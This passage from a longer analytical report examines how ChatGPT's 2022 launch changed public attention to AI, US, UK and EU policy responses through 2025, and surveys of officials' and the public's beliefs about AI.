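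That box departed from OpenAI's earlier practice. When the company opened the API in 2020, it required developers to pass a review before releasing an application to the public. It favoured applications that limited what users could do, and regarded open-ended ones, which allow "frictionless generation of large amounts of customizable text", as especially vulnerable to misuse. Most ordinary people who encountered GPT-3 before ChatGPT therefore did so inside somebody else's product, where it searched or completed text for one purpose. They could read some of those 4.5 billion words a day without finding out what else the model could do. ChatGPT was almost exactly the kind of application OpenAI had been wary of in 2020, now with filters and more cautious training.

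In its launch post, OpenAI called ChatGPT the latest step in its iterative deployment and said the release was meant to gather user feedback. It also ran a contest for people who reported problems, with prizes of up to $500 in API credits. Nothing in the post suggests that OpenAI expected public opinion to shift, which is consistent with its staff's low bets and Altman's later puzzlement.

OpenAI drew a lesson from the surprise within a few months. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it described asking expert forecasters how to launch GPT-4 without speeding up the AI race. They suggested a quieter publicity strategy than the one for GPT-3 and a further six months' delay. OpenAI said that recent deployments had shown the limits of launching quietly, particularly for "novel accessible capabilities". It did not name ChatGPT, but no other deployment seems to fit. The word "accessible" is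 important because the abilities were not very new to anyone who had used the API that year.

### How much attention it drew

For *Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter* (2023), Miyazaki, Murayama and colleagues collected English-language tweets from January 2019 to 26 March 2023 that mentioned particular AI tools. After removing suspected bots and words with other meanings, they had about three million tweets. Dividing each tool's total by the number of days since its launch gives a rough idea of scale.

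| Tool | Launch date used in the study | Tweets by 26 March 2023 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 14 February 2019 | 30,397 | 20 |
| GPT-3 | 11 June 2020 | 237,190 | 230 |
| Midjourney (images) | 21 March 2022 | 350,419 | 940 |
| Stable Diffusion (images) | 22 August 2022 | 230,264 | 1,060 |
| ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | 1,751,065 | 15,000 |
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 245,174 | 18,900 |

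ChatGPT drew more than sixty times as many tweets a day as GPT-3, although the two are technically similar in many ways. The comparison favours recent launches, because the averages for older tools include long quiet periods. GPT-4's average covers only thirteen days, all close to its launch, and GPT-4 could draw on the audience ChatGPT had already attracted.

Tool names are a poor guide to interest in AI as a whole, so Miyazaki and colleagues also followed a random sample of tweets with the hashtags #AI and #ArtificialIntelligence from May 2020. The number of people using these hashtags each week stayed about level until December 2022 and then rose fast. Google searches followed the same pattern in the United States and worldwide. Interest therefore stayed about level through the release of GPT-3, the end of its waiting list, and the releases of InstructGPT and the image generators. It also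 did not visibly change in June 2022, when a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, told the *Washington Post* that he believed LaMDA was sentient and newspapers around the world covered his claim. Hearing about a remarkable chatbot that nobody could try apparently did little to raise interest, although a dispute over sentience may also have been a poor way to tell people what the chatbot was good for.

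The rise was steep and spread across many occupations. Lawyers, teachers and salespeople were more prominent in the discussion of AI tools than in Twitter discussion generally. Of the thirty most common occupations in the data, only streamers were less prominent. People mostly tried ChatGPT on things they already cared about. They posted screenshots of their chats, and the roughly 94,000 that the researchers could read included requests for rap lyrics, translations, recipes and information about Covid vaccines.

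Attention is only a rough measure of belief, though. When Miyazaki and colleagues compared AI tweets from before and after the launch, the most distinctive words, apart from tool names, included "data" and "datascience" before it and "memecoins" and "binance" after it. Cryptocurrency promoters had begun tweeting about AI, so part of the jump is advertising. Many people learned that AI could write, but fewer seem to have learned how often it was wrong. The researchers were surprised to find almost no discussion of chatbots making things up, which is one of the first things a user with accurate beliefs about the 2022 model would have known.

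In *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence*, Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues (2025) analysed 3.8 million tweets about ChatGPT by 1.6 million users in 117 countries, from the launch to 1 February 2023. People whose jobs depended on programming or mathematics tended to join the conversation early and approve of ChatGPT, while those whose jobs depended on writing joined later and were more sceptical. The conversation grew more critical over the two months, mainly because sceptics joined, and the early users had not changed their minds.

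This looks a good deal like sticky information, with some groups catching up weeks after others. Tweets can't show what the majority who didn't tweet believed, and people can be critical of ChatGPT without having a low opinion of its abilities. Still, the jump in public attention that looks instantaneous on a yearly graph happened group by group over a period of weeks.

Rauchfleisch and colleagues treat the launch as a focusing event, one that concentrates public attention on an issue and starts an argument about what it means. They make a persuasive case that most people had no direct experience of AI and that ChatGPT gave them something to argue about. They also call the launch a "carefully staged" media event, designed to create spectacle and draw in a mass audience. This is hard to reconcile with a "low-key research preview" that many of OpenAI's own employees did not know about. Most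 of the spectacle came from users posting what the chatbot had written for them.

The paper also suggests that OpenAI's image generator DALL·E had caused less stir because far more jobs involve writing than drawing, and because people find machine-made text harder to tell from human work than machine-made pictures. It adds that Microsoft's decision to build ChatGPT's technology into its products led people to take ChatGPT more seriously. That may have mattered later, but the Bing chatbot appeared after the last tweet in the paper's sample, so it can't explain the reaction in the first two months.

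### An old model and a new audience

If the size of the shock depended on how far ChatGPT surpassed the models people could already use, the shock should have been small, because developers could already buy access to models nearly as good. The most advanced models at OpenAI and Anthropic did not change on 30 November, and the public learned nothing about GPT-4 or Claude from the launch. Yet public interest rose more sharply than at any time in the previous three years. This evidence favours the explanation that releasing a model in an attractive form produces the jump.

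A defender of early release can reasonably answer that the older models had hardly been released in the sense that matters for public belief, because almost nobody had seen them. Tens of thousands of developers are a tiny share of any country's voters. By the previous section's arithmetic, releases like these close so little of the gap between belief and capability that it never levels off at any realistic size. It keeps growing almost as fast as AI improves, just as it would if the company had published nothing. The perception overhang therefore grew every quarter even though OpenAI had been releasing models since 2020.

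This answer preserves the argument for warning the public but changes what a developer has to do. OpenAI had withheld a free, general-purpose assistant that anyone could talk to. It could probably have offered a crude one in early 2021, when customers first had access to its instruction-following models. It is impossible to know whether an earlier release would have made the jump in beliefs smaller, though the claim that withholding caused the shock depends on whether it would have. The 2020 rules on open-ended applications had a defensible safety reason, so caution about misuse was part of what kept the public from learning.

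OpenAI reported in *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (3 November 2022) that more than three million people were using DALL·E to make over four million images a day. They typed a request and got back something most of them would have thought impossible two years earlier. Yet interest in AI in general stayed level until December, so an easy interface and a surprising ability were not enough to raise it. ChatGPT also applied to work that many people do every day. It may have helped that people notice a yes-or-no change, such as a computer becoming able to hold a conversation, more readily than a rising score.

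The shock probably had several causes that multiplied one another. Most people had not seen years of AI progress, and then a single product showed much of it to very many people in a form relevant to their own lives. The product would have revealed less if public beliefs had not fallen so far behind, and without it, OpenAI could not have narrowed that gap by releasing more models to developers.

### Whether a later launch would have served as well

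On LessWrong, a forum where many people who work on AI safety write, an OpenAI employee commented under *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* that safety researchers, himself included, had been too pessimistic about releasing models gradually. He declared his conflict of interest. Another commenter agreed that letting the public use models had gone well but doubted that doing so gradually had helped. This commenter argued that OpenAI could have held ChatGPT back and launched it with GPT-4 in 2023. Competitors such as Google DeepMind would then have sped up some months later, and the commenter thought the public would have become just as aware of AI progress.

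The immediate reply was that ChatGPT caused the awakening, so the awakening would have come later by the same number of months. The commenter granted this but thought the extra shock of going straight to GPT-4 would probably have made up for the lost time. Someone else pointed out that GPT-4 was expensive to run, and that when it arrived OpenAI offered it to paying subscribers with a cap on messages. Most people would still have formed their impressions from the weaker free model, so they would not have felt the larger shock.

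ChatGPT came out only 104 days, or about fifteen weeks, before GPT-4. Holding it back until then would have given the public fifteen weeks' less warning and delayed the race by at most about as long, unless the early start compounded in some way. One participant in a related discussion thought the timing might matter differently for investors and governments. Investment may follow how impressive AI is in absolute terms, in which case GPT-4 would have attracted the money in March anyway. Governments need calendar time once they are paying attention, so they benefit more from an earlier start. The same participant read reporting in the *New York Times* as implying that in November OpenAI had rushed out something it would otherwise have combined with GPT-4. If so, a delayed launch would have been fairly close to the company's plan.

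The case for delay assumes that a stronger model would cause a proportionately stronger reaction, and little in the record supports that. The public had barely responded to GPT-3, a huge advance on GPT-2, but responded enormously to a chat version of something already on sale. GPT-4 did get a quarter of a million tweets in thirteen days despite its restrictions, but it had an audience waiting. If GPT-4 had launched together with the free chatbot, it might have frightened journalists and legislative staff, who could afford a subscription, and left everyone else with the same impression they got in December. Because journalists and legislative staff write articles and laws, the argument that rate limits would have muted the shock is weaker for policy attention than for public opinion.

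The argument against delay also applies to the period before ChatGPT's release. If a free chatbot on an older model was enough to change the public's beliefs, OpenAI did not need to wait until November 2022 either. Anyone who regrets the fifteen weeks that a joint launch would have lost should also regret the much longer period in which the company had instruction-following models but gave the public no way to talk to them. *Briefly how I've updated since ChatGPT* makes a related point, without recommending a schedule, that later events happen with a greater overhang of technology and computing power. It also reports that the public was more receptive than expected, which suggests that fear of a dismissive response had been one bad reason to wait.

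### Anthropic's decision to wait

In a March 2023 statement of its views on safety, Anthropic said it had trained the first Claude in spring 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research before offering it to the public. It did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities, and it was wary of demonstrating frontier abilities even without publishing how it had produced them. It began to offer the model after the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed, mostly because of ChatGPT.

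*Decoding Intentions*, an October 2023 paper by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examines costly signals, actions that are credible as statements of intent because whoever takes them has something to lose. Toner was then on OpenAI's board. The paper interprets Anthropic's decision to give up the chance to be first in the market as a costly signal of restraint. By waiting for a rival to release a similarly capable product, Anthropic had avoided setting off the hurry and corner-cutting that ChatGPT's release seemed to provoke among large technology companies. The paper also treats the long account of risks that OpenAI published alongside GPT-4 as a real signal of concern for safety, but one that the noise around ChatGPT had largely drowned out.

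Their analysis concerns what competitors and governments could infer about a company's intentions. Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back did not inform public beliefs about AI at the time, because few outsiders knew it had such a model. The company disclosed the decision only when it was about to release Claude. If it had published a careful account of Claude's abilities in the summer of 2022, that would have tested whether people can learn from description alone, but it judged that doing so might itself intensify the AI race. One LessWrong commenter suspected that silence had not prevented this, and guessed that competition from Anthropic had brought forward the releases of both ChatGPT and GPT-4.

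The decision did the public little harm because OpenAI behaved differently and launched a comparable product some months later. A company that releases a model only after others have shown the public something nearly as good can never be the one to correct an outdated belief. If OpenAI and Google had followed the same rule in 2022, each company would have been waiting for another to go first, and the public would have kept judging AI by what it had already seen.

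## What governments did in 2023, and how much of it ChatGPT caused

ChatGPT had drawn governments' attention within about five months. In 2023 the American president called in the heads of the leading AI companies and later signed a long executive order, Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety, and the European Union agreed on a law covering models like the one behind ChatGPT. Altman has cited this sort of attention as a success of OpenAI's strategy. But officials had started some of this work before ChatGPT existed, and the American executive order lasted less than fifteen months.

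### The record in order

| Date | What governments did | What else happened |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | European Commission proposes the AI Act | |
| October 2022 | White House publishes its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights | |
| 30 November 2022 | | OpenAI launches ChatGPT |
| 6 December 2022 | EU member states adopt their version of the AI Act | |
| January 2023 | US standards agency publishes its AI Risk Management Framework | |
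| March 2023 | Britain proposes light regulation in a white paper | OpenAI launches GPT-4; an open letter calls for a pause |
| 1 May 2023 | | Geoffrey Hinton announces that he has left Google |
| 4 May 2023 | White House meets four AI chief executives | |
| 11 May 2023 | Two European Parliament committees back rules for models like GPT-4 | |
| 16 May 2023 | Senate subcommittee questions Altman | |
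| 30 May 2023 | | Researchers and executives sign a statement on extinction risk |
| 21 July 2023 | Seven companies make voluntary commitments to the White House | |
| 12 September 2023 | Eight more companies join them | |
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs Executive Order 14110 | |
| 1–2 November 2023 | Britain hosts the summit at Bletchley Park | |
| 9 December 2023 | EU negotiators agree the AI Act | |

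Vice President Kamala Harris led the meeting on 4 May with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google. President Joe Biden dropped by and, according to the White House (2023), stressed that companies must make sure their products are safe "before they are deployed or made public". The group also discussed how open the companies should be about their systems, and how to test the systems and protect them from attackers. The Ghana Report's *White House tells tech CEOs they have ‘moral duty’ on AI* quotes Biden telling the executives, "I hope you can educate us".

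Twelve days later Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee with Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, opened by playing a recording of remarks written by ChatGPT and read in a voice that software had cloned from his speeches. In the transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), he then asks what would have happened if the chatbot had written an endorsement of Vladimir Putin.

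The seven companies in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised, among other things, to test models for security before release and to share information about managing risks, according to a summary by the privacy group EPIC, *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023). Officials called the promises "an important bridge to government action" in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

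Biden's executive order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), placed "the highest urgency" on governing AI safely and gave the speed of AI progress as a reason for the United States to lead. It required developers of advanced models to report to the government and told agencies to address effects on privacy, civil rights and jobs. Two days after the order, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park promising to cooperate on the risks of the most capable models.

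### What the bill counts measure

People who want to show the size of the policy shock usually quote the number of AI bills in Congress, which rose from 88 in 2022 to 181 in 2023 according to the *AI Index Report 2024* from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* lowered the 2023 figure to 171 and counted 221 bills for 2024. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* drops the series and counts witnesses at congressional hearings on AI instead.

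Comparing 2022 with 2023 exaggerates the jump. Bills that haven't passed die at the end of each two-year Congress and sponsors have to reintroduce them, so members tend to file more bills in the first year of a Congress, such as 2023, than in the second, such as 2022. The fairer comparison is with 2021, for which the index's 2022 edition gave 130 bills. That makes the increase about 40 per cent rather than a doubling. The 2024 figure is better evidence of a lasting change, because the count rose in a year when it would normally fall.

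| Count | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI bills proposed in Congress, first count | 88 | 181 | – | – |
| AI bills proposed in Congress, revised count | – | 171 | 221 | – |
| Witnesses at AI hearings in Congress | 18 | 131 | – | 102 |
| Federal regulations on AI | 16 | 25 | 59 | 58 |
| AI laws passed by states | – | 49 | 131 | 150 |
| State AI bills, software industry's count | about 35 | 191 | – | – |
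| State AI bills, university's count | – | 132 | 470 | – |
| State AI bills, lobbying firm's count | – | – | 634 | 1,208 |

The usual figures for the states, 191 bills and 14 laws in 2023, come from BSA, a software trade association that stopped counting in late September. Its *State AI Legislation Surges by 440% in 2023* (2023) found bills in 31 states, and the 440 per cent increase implies about 35 bills in 2022. Virginia Commonwealth University's Wilder School counted only 132 bills in 2023 and 888 from 2019 to 2024. Its total for 2024 was 470, which leaves 286 for 2019 to 2022, or about 72 a year. By that count, state legislators proposed somewhat less than twice as many AI bills in 2023 as in an average earlier year, and the larger increase came in 2024. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* (2025) reports that the number of bills almost doubled again in 2025.

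The definition of an AI bill matters as much as the dates. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Overview of US State Legislative Bills on AI in 2023* covers only bills that would regulate how businesses develop or use AI, and lists 43. Four of them had become law, in Indiana, Montana, Tennessee and Texas, and all four were general consumer privacy laws with provisions on AI. Most of the AI-related state laws taking effect that year were of the same kind, according to EPIC's *The State of State AI Laws* (2023). States were already passing privacy laws like these before ChatGPT was released. There were exceptions, such as a Massachusetts bill aimed at ChatGPT and similar models (LexisNexis, 2023), which its sponsor had used ChatGPT to help write.

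Legislators around the world talked about AI much more in 2023 than in 2022, but they did not pass more laws about it. Stanford HAI first counted 2,175 mentions of AI in legislative proceedings in 2023, up from 1,247 in 2022. It later counted 30 new AI laws worldwide in 2023 and 40 in 2024, both below the 2022 total, which remains the highest in that series. The pattern was similar in the United States, where about 10 per cent of AI bills in Congress became law in 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *The 2023 AI Index Report* (2023), compared with 4 of 221 in 2024.

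There was hardly any burst of lawmaking in 2023, so these numbers can't be evidence that ChatGPT caused one. Attention to AI did rise sharply, with the number of witnesses at congressional AI hearings going up sevenfold in one year.

### A focusing event without a disaster

In the 1980s, the political scientist John Kingdon argued that officials know about far more problems than they can deal with, and that a crisis or a striking event can push one of them ahead of others that are just as serious. Even then, he thought, policy changes only if somebody already has a workable proposal and the political mood allows it. Attention, a proposal and a favorable mood seldom coincide for long, so advocates without a draft ready tend to miss their chance.

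Thomas Birkland later gave a stricter definition of a focusing event, based on earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Such an event is sudden and fairly rare. It does harm, or shows that greater harm could follow, and the harm affects a particular place or group. The public and policymakers learn of it at almost the same time.

ChatGPT fits some of this definition well, because its launch was sudden and legislators found out about it when their constituents did. But it had injured almost nobody, so it could count as a focusing event only because of the harm people imagined later models doing. Blumenthal told the hearing that the chatbot's essays and newspaper columns "feel like novelties" and then described his "biggest nightmare", a new industrial revolution that puts millions out of work.

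The timing in Birkland's definition is a problem for the argument that early release helps governments. AI companies know about a model months before they release it, so they could warn regulators in a way that nobody can warn them about an earthquake. To write rules early, officials need to learn about a model before the public does, or at least while the public is still calm. A popular launch informs everyone at once, so officials have to start thinking about the problem just as voters and journalists begin asking what they are doing about it. Private briefings or limited access would have given officials a head start, but would have done nothing to inform the public.

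Jones and Baumgartner's theory, which they tested on budgets, is that bursts of activity interrupt long periods of calm. This describes Congress fairly well. Congress's AI hearings drew 5 witnesses in 2017, 18 in 2022 and 131 in 2023, and still drew 102 in 2025. In the theory, a burst often leaves attention higher than before because it creates new committees, experts and interest groups with a reason to stay involved. The theory fits state legislatures less well. Their laws rose from 49 to 131 to 150 over three years, which looks more like a steep climb than a burst, and the number of bills was still growing in 2025.

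Rauchfleisch and colleagues treated ChatGPT's launch as a focusing event, but they studied conversation on Twitter, not lawmaking. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed local officials in 2022 and 2023 for *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*. They noted that many analysts credit ChatGPT with the surge in AI regulation, but said they could not rule out other influences. GPT-4, two popular image generators and the chatbots from Microsoft and Google also came out between the two surveys. A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effects of these releases, so the remaining evidence is the dates of government actions and what officials said about them.

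### Which measures ChatGPT can explain

The strongest testimony for ChatGPT's influence came from Josh Hawley, the senior Republican at the Senate hearing, who said that "a year ago, we couldn't have had this hearing" because the technology had not yet burst into public consciousness. OpenAI was already selling a similar model in May 2022, so by his account it was public awareness that had changed. The White House's guest list also suggests that public awareness mattered, since it consisted of the companies behind the best-known chatbots and their main investors.

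The effects of GPT-4 and the experts' warnings are harder to separate from ChatGPT's. The Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023 asked companies to stop training anything stronger than GPT-4 for at least six months, and Fortune (2023) described it as a response to GPT-4's release. Hinton, a founder of modern neural networks, said he had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and he told interviewers that recent models, including GPT-4, had changed his mind about how near those dangers were. Because these people were reacting to what the best models could do, many of them would probably have spoken up in 2023 even if OpenAI had never built a free chatbot, though Habryka conceded that people might not have taken them seriously without one.

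The extinction statement came too late to have caused the White House meeting or the Senate hearing, but it may have influenced what followed. In March, Britain's white paper had left AI to existing regulators and proposed no new law. On 7 June, the British government announced a summit on AI safety. Eight days earlier, leading researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed the statement, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The timing suggests a connection, but governments rarely plan a summit in eight days, and the prime minister had already met the same three executives in May.

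The content of Biden's order also owes more to experts than to the experience of using ChatGPT. It defines a "dual-use foundation model" as a large general model that could pose a serious threat to security, for example by helping amateurs make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks or evading human control through deception. People would not have discovered these dangers by asking ChatGPT for recipes and rap lyrics in December 2022, but researchers and developers had been describing them for years. ChatGPT most likely got AI onto the president's agenda, and his staff then relied on these descriptions to write the order. This counts against the claim that release itself informs policymakers, though it is compatible with the weaker claim that release makes them willing to learn.

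Another cause was politicians' regret over having left the internet companies alone. Blumenthal said that Congress had "failed to meet the moment on social media" and now had an obligation to act on AI before the risks became real. State legislators seemed similarly determined, according to Axios' *States are introducing 50 AI-related bills per week* (2024), and some of the most prominent had come to AI from work on privacy. Congress might have been much less receptive if ChatGPT had been released in 2010, when fewer politicians had this regret.

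The European law depended least on ChatGPT. The Commission's 2021 draft regulated AI according to its use, with strict duties for systems such as those that select job applicants. Models with no fixed purpose fitted badly into that scheme. Member states saw the problem during 2021 and 2022 and negotiated a section on general-purpose AI before ChatGPT's launch, then adopted it six days after. But that section left the actual requirements to a later decision by the Commission. DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony* mentions a vote by committees that put specific duties into the law itself. The final text kept that approach despite resistance from France, Germany and Italy in November 2023. So ChatGPT probably did not put general-purpose models on the EU's agenda, but it made it much harder to defend leaving the requirements vague.

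The 2021 draft is also a small piece of evidence for the argument that OpenAI had kept the public and policymakers uninformed. When the Commission published it, developers had been using GPT-3 for ten months and newspapers had written about it, but the draft had no provisions for models of that kind. If ordinary people had been talking to a crude chatbot by then, the Commission might well have covered such models from the start, and the EU would have had two and a half years to work out the rules instead of settling them in the last months of negotiation.

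### Considered rules or a rush

Biden's order came eleven months after ChatGPT's launch, which is fast for a government but not panicked. It drew on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and the Risk Management Framework, which officials had largely written before the launch. The voluntary commitments were more rushed. The White House had no statute to enforce, so it asked companies for promises, and officials were open about using them as a stopgap until something better was ready.

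Richard Durbin, who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, told the hearing that the Senate was created to "slow things down" and that government would have to "scramble to keep up" with innovation. The week before, his committee had approved four bills on the abuse of children on social media, an issue he said had been waiting for almost two decades. If Congress usually moves that slowly, releasing a chatbot a year or two earlier would not have given it time to write AI law. It might have given more time to executive agencies and the EU, which move faster or had already begun.

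Seeing a model launched without warning seems to have made officials want more control over launches in 2023, which is not quite the lesson iterative deployment is supposed to teach. Biden told the executives that they should make sure a product is safe before the public gets it. The first of the July commitments was testing before release, and the order calls for evaluating AI systems and reducing their risks "before they are put to use". The officials' conclusion was reasonable and may have been useful, but a company that releases models to educate governments should not assume that governments will conclude that release is good.

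Biden's request that the executives educate him raises another problem, because companies that had just surprised the government were among its main teachers. Stanford HAI found that industry's share of witnesses at congressional AI hearings rose from 13 per cent in the 2017–18 Congress to 37 per cent in the one that began in 2025, while universities' share fell from 26 to 15 per cent. Much of this shift reflects where the best models are now built, and engineers at those companies know things that professors don't, but they also have an interest in what legislators come to believe.

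On balance, the American response looks more like a reaction to surprise than a result of learning about AI. Its timing followed public excitement, and it first produced meetings and promises. Where officials already had a draft or a framework, as in Europe and in parts of the executive order, they could use the pressure to revise and finish it.

### What lasted

Donald Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. In a second order, published in the Federal Register (2025), he told officials to review everything that agencies had done under it. Trump could undo the centrepiece of the American response on his own because Congress had never put it into law. The voluntary commitments had no legal force, and they were a bridge to government action that was now gone.

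The Bletchley process did better but later lost some support. Countries met again in Seoul in May 2024 and agreed to link their new AI safety institutes in a network, which held its first meeting that November. But in Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign a declaration on inclusive and ethical AI that 60 countries supported. A new British government had already cancelled £1.3 billion that its predecessor had promised in 2023 for computing and AI research. Britain kept the institute it had set up to test advanced models and renamed it the AI Security Institute.

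The EU's rules have lasted best. Duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Act gave the Commission power to fine them from August 2026. State laws have also survived, with setbacks. Colorado postponed its law on algorithmic discrimination, and Texas cut most of the duties on private companies from its bill before passing it. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Even so, 29 states had enacted AI legislation by mid-2026, according to Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026). California's law of September 2025, which makes developers of large models disclose their safety procedures and report incidents, restored some of the revoked order's requirements.

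Kingdon's theory explains much of this pattern. The EU had a proposal ready when attention to AI rose, and the states had privacy laws to extend. Congress had many bills, but its members didn't agree on which to pass. The speed of a response seems to have been a poor guide to how long it would last, since the White House acted months before the EU finished, but its order was later revoked.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, offer another reason why the American measures proved so fragile. They find little strong evidence that the warnings since ChatGPT made the public more interested in regulating AI. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit. People tell pollsters that they favour strong rules, but they rank AI well below issues such as war and unemployment. When the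 public ranks an issue that low, they argue, lobbyists and institutions mostly decide what happens to it. On this view, Biden's order had supporters, but not many voters would miss it.

The search evidence is weaker than it looks. Search-trend services usually scale their figures to the highest point in the period, so a large peak in 2025 can make earlier rises look negligible. People can also care about a policy without searching for it by name. Trippenbach and colleagues have a reason to stress that the old message failed, because they want to mobilize the public with a different one, about jobs and children. But their main distinction is a good one, because people can become more curious about a product without demanding laws about it.

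In their data, searches for "AI regulation" finally rose in late August 2025, when the public had been using ChatGPT for almost three years. The rise followed news reports about a teenager, Adam Raine, who had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. His death fits Birkland's definition far better than ChatGPT's launch did, because it had a victim parents could picture. American lawmakers and regulators stepped up their scrutiny of companion chatbots, and in October California enacted a law requiring their operators to have safety procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts.

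## Surveys taken before and after ChatGPT

It's hard to tell from counts of bills and hearings what politicians thought of AI. Hatz and colleagues got closer by asking elected officials in American counties, municipalities and townships the same questions in spring 2022, half a year before ChatGPT's launch, and again in May and June 2023. They got 524 complete responses the first time and 504 the second. These officials don't write national law, but states sometimes borrow from local policies, as Washington state did from Seattle's AI guidelines.

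| Share of officials who | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that the government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| – Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| – Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| Expected AI to have a negative overall effect on the US by 2100 | 35% | 55% |
| Expected a positive effect by 2100 | 37% | 22% |

Support for regulation rose most among Republicans, though the parties' shifts did not differ to a statistically significant degree. Before answering the question about 2100, half the officials read a reminder that some children born in their community might live to see that year. The reminder did not significantly change their answers.

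The officials' views on AI's effects on jobs, surveillance, misinformation and other matters, and on policies such as a robot tax, did not change significantly in the main analysis, which treated "don't know" as a neutral answer. When Hatz and colleagues instead estimated how the undecided would have answered, the 2023 officials were significantly more pessimistic about quality of life, the economy, democracy and misinformation. Support for particular policies stayed about level under both methods, even though officials became keener on regulation in general.

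Across the two years, 52 per cent of officials did not feel adequately informed to make decisions about AI, while 30 per cent did. A majority also thought their own local government was unlikely to face such decisions in the next few years. This fits the impression from the federal record that the events of 2023 made officials want action before they knew what to do. But it is weak evidence about a perception overhang, because nobody asked the officials what they thought AI could do. An official might have come to support regulation because a chatbot astonished her, or because newspapers were suddenly reporting many scientists' warnings about human extinction.

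### Why two samples can't isolate ChatGPT

Chance alone can't explain the rise in support for regulation, since two samples of this size would seldom differ by more than about six points. But different people answered in each year, so we don't know how many officials changed their minds. The 2023 sample had slightly more Republicans (59 per cent, compared with 55 per cent in the earlier one), which should have lowered support a little. The samples may also have differed in ways nobody measured. For example, officials with strong views on AI may have been more willing to finish a questionnaire about it after ChatGPT.

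Interviewing the same officials twice would have removed that problem but not the larger one. By the second survey, everyone interviewed had also lived through the release of GPT-4 and the experts' warnings. To isolate ChatGPT's effect, the researchers would have needed a group of officials who had heard everything except the news about ChatGPT. And with only one survey from before the launch, they could not check whether support was already rising.

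### What the public believed in 2021 and 2023

The AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) surveys, reported in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025), have the same limits but deal more directly with beliefs about AI itself. The researchers asked 1,232 American adults in November and December 2021, and a fresh sample of 1,169 in April and May 2023, whether AI systems have minds, whether people should protect or ban them, and when sentient AI would arrive. They defined sentience as the capacity for good and bad experiences. A further 1,099 people answered extra questions in mid-2023.

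Anthis and colleagues were surprised by how much of a mind people attributed to AI in 2021, when hardly anyone had talked to a capable chatbot. People already had ideas about AI, presumably from films and the news, and some of those ideas went beyond what the technology could do. The invented example used earlier leaves this out, since it has public belief start at zero and follow the latest release.

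Between the two surveys, people came to see more of a mind in AI, felt more concern for its welfare and felt more threatened by it. They also expected sentient AI sooner. By 2023, one in five adults believed that some existing AI system was sentient, and the median forecast was that sentient AI would arrive in five years. That year, 63 per cent favoured banning AI smarter than humans and 69 per cent favoured banning sentient AI. These percentages may be somewhat too high, because people tend to agree with the statements in questionnaires.

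The 2023 respondents also gave a median forecast of two years until artificial general intelligence (AGI). Specialists expected a much longer wait. In a large survey of AI researchers that autumn, the combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. The two surveys asked different questions, and many members of the public would not have defined AGI as researchers do. Someone who found ChatGPT about as clever as an ordinary person could easily have believed that AGI was nearly here. Even so, the public's forecast was too early, since no leading developer claimed to have built AGI when the two years ran out in mid-2025.

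On these questions, many Americans thought AI was more advanced than it was, whereas the case for early release assumes that outsiders lag behind the technology and that a release helps them catch up. ChatGPT may have led Americans to overestimate AI further, because a machine that converses fluently seems to have a mind whether or not it does. We can't confirm that from the surveys, since the pause letter and Lemoine's claims about LaMDA also came between them. But the results make it hard to call the public of 2023 complacent. Hatz and colleagues mention another comparison in which American voters rated society-wide dangers from AI as more likely and more serious than AI experts did.

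### The same people, two years apart

Researchers in Denmark avoided the problem of changing samples by surveying the same people twice. In the spring of 2022 and again in 2024, they asked residents of the Central Denmark Region whether the benefits of using AI in healthcare outweighed the risks, and 5,899 people answered both times. In 2024 they also asked whether people had used ChatGPT, so they could compare those who had with those who hadn't, which the American surveys didn't allow.

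| View of AI in healthcare | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits outweigh risks | 40% | 35% |
| Risks outweigh benefits | 3.3% | 6.7% |

In 2022 a further 37 per cent were unsure, and using ChatGPT seemed to make the most difference in this group. Of the unsure people who later tried it, 29 per cent saw more benefits than risks by 2024, compared with 14 per cent of those who never tried it. After the researchers adjusted for age, sex, education and diabetes, the odds of coming to see more benefits than risks, rather than staying unsure, were about three times as high for users. Among people who already had an opinion, ChatGPT users were no more likely than non-users to change sides, but they were much less likely to switch to "don't know".

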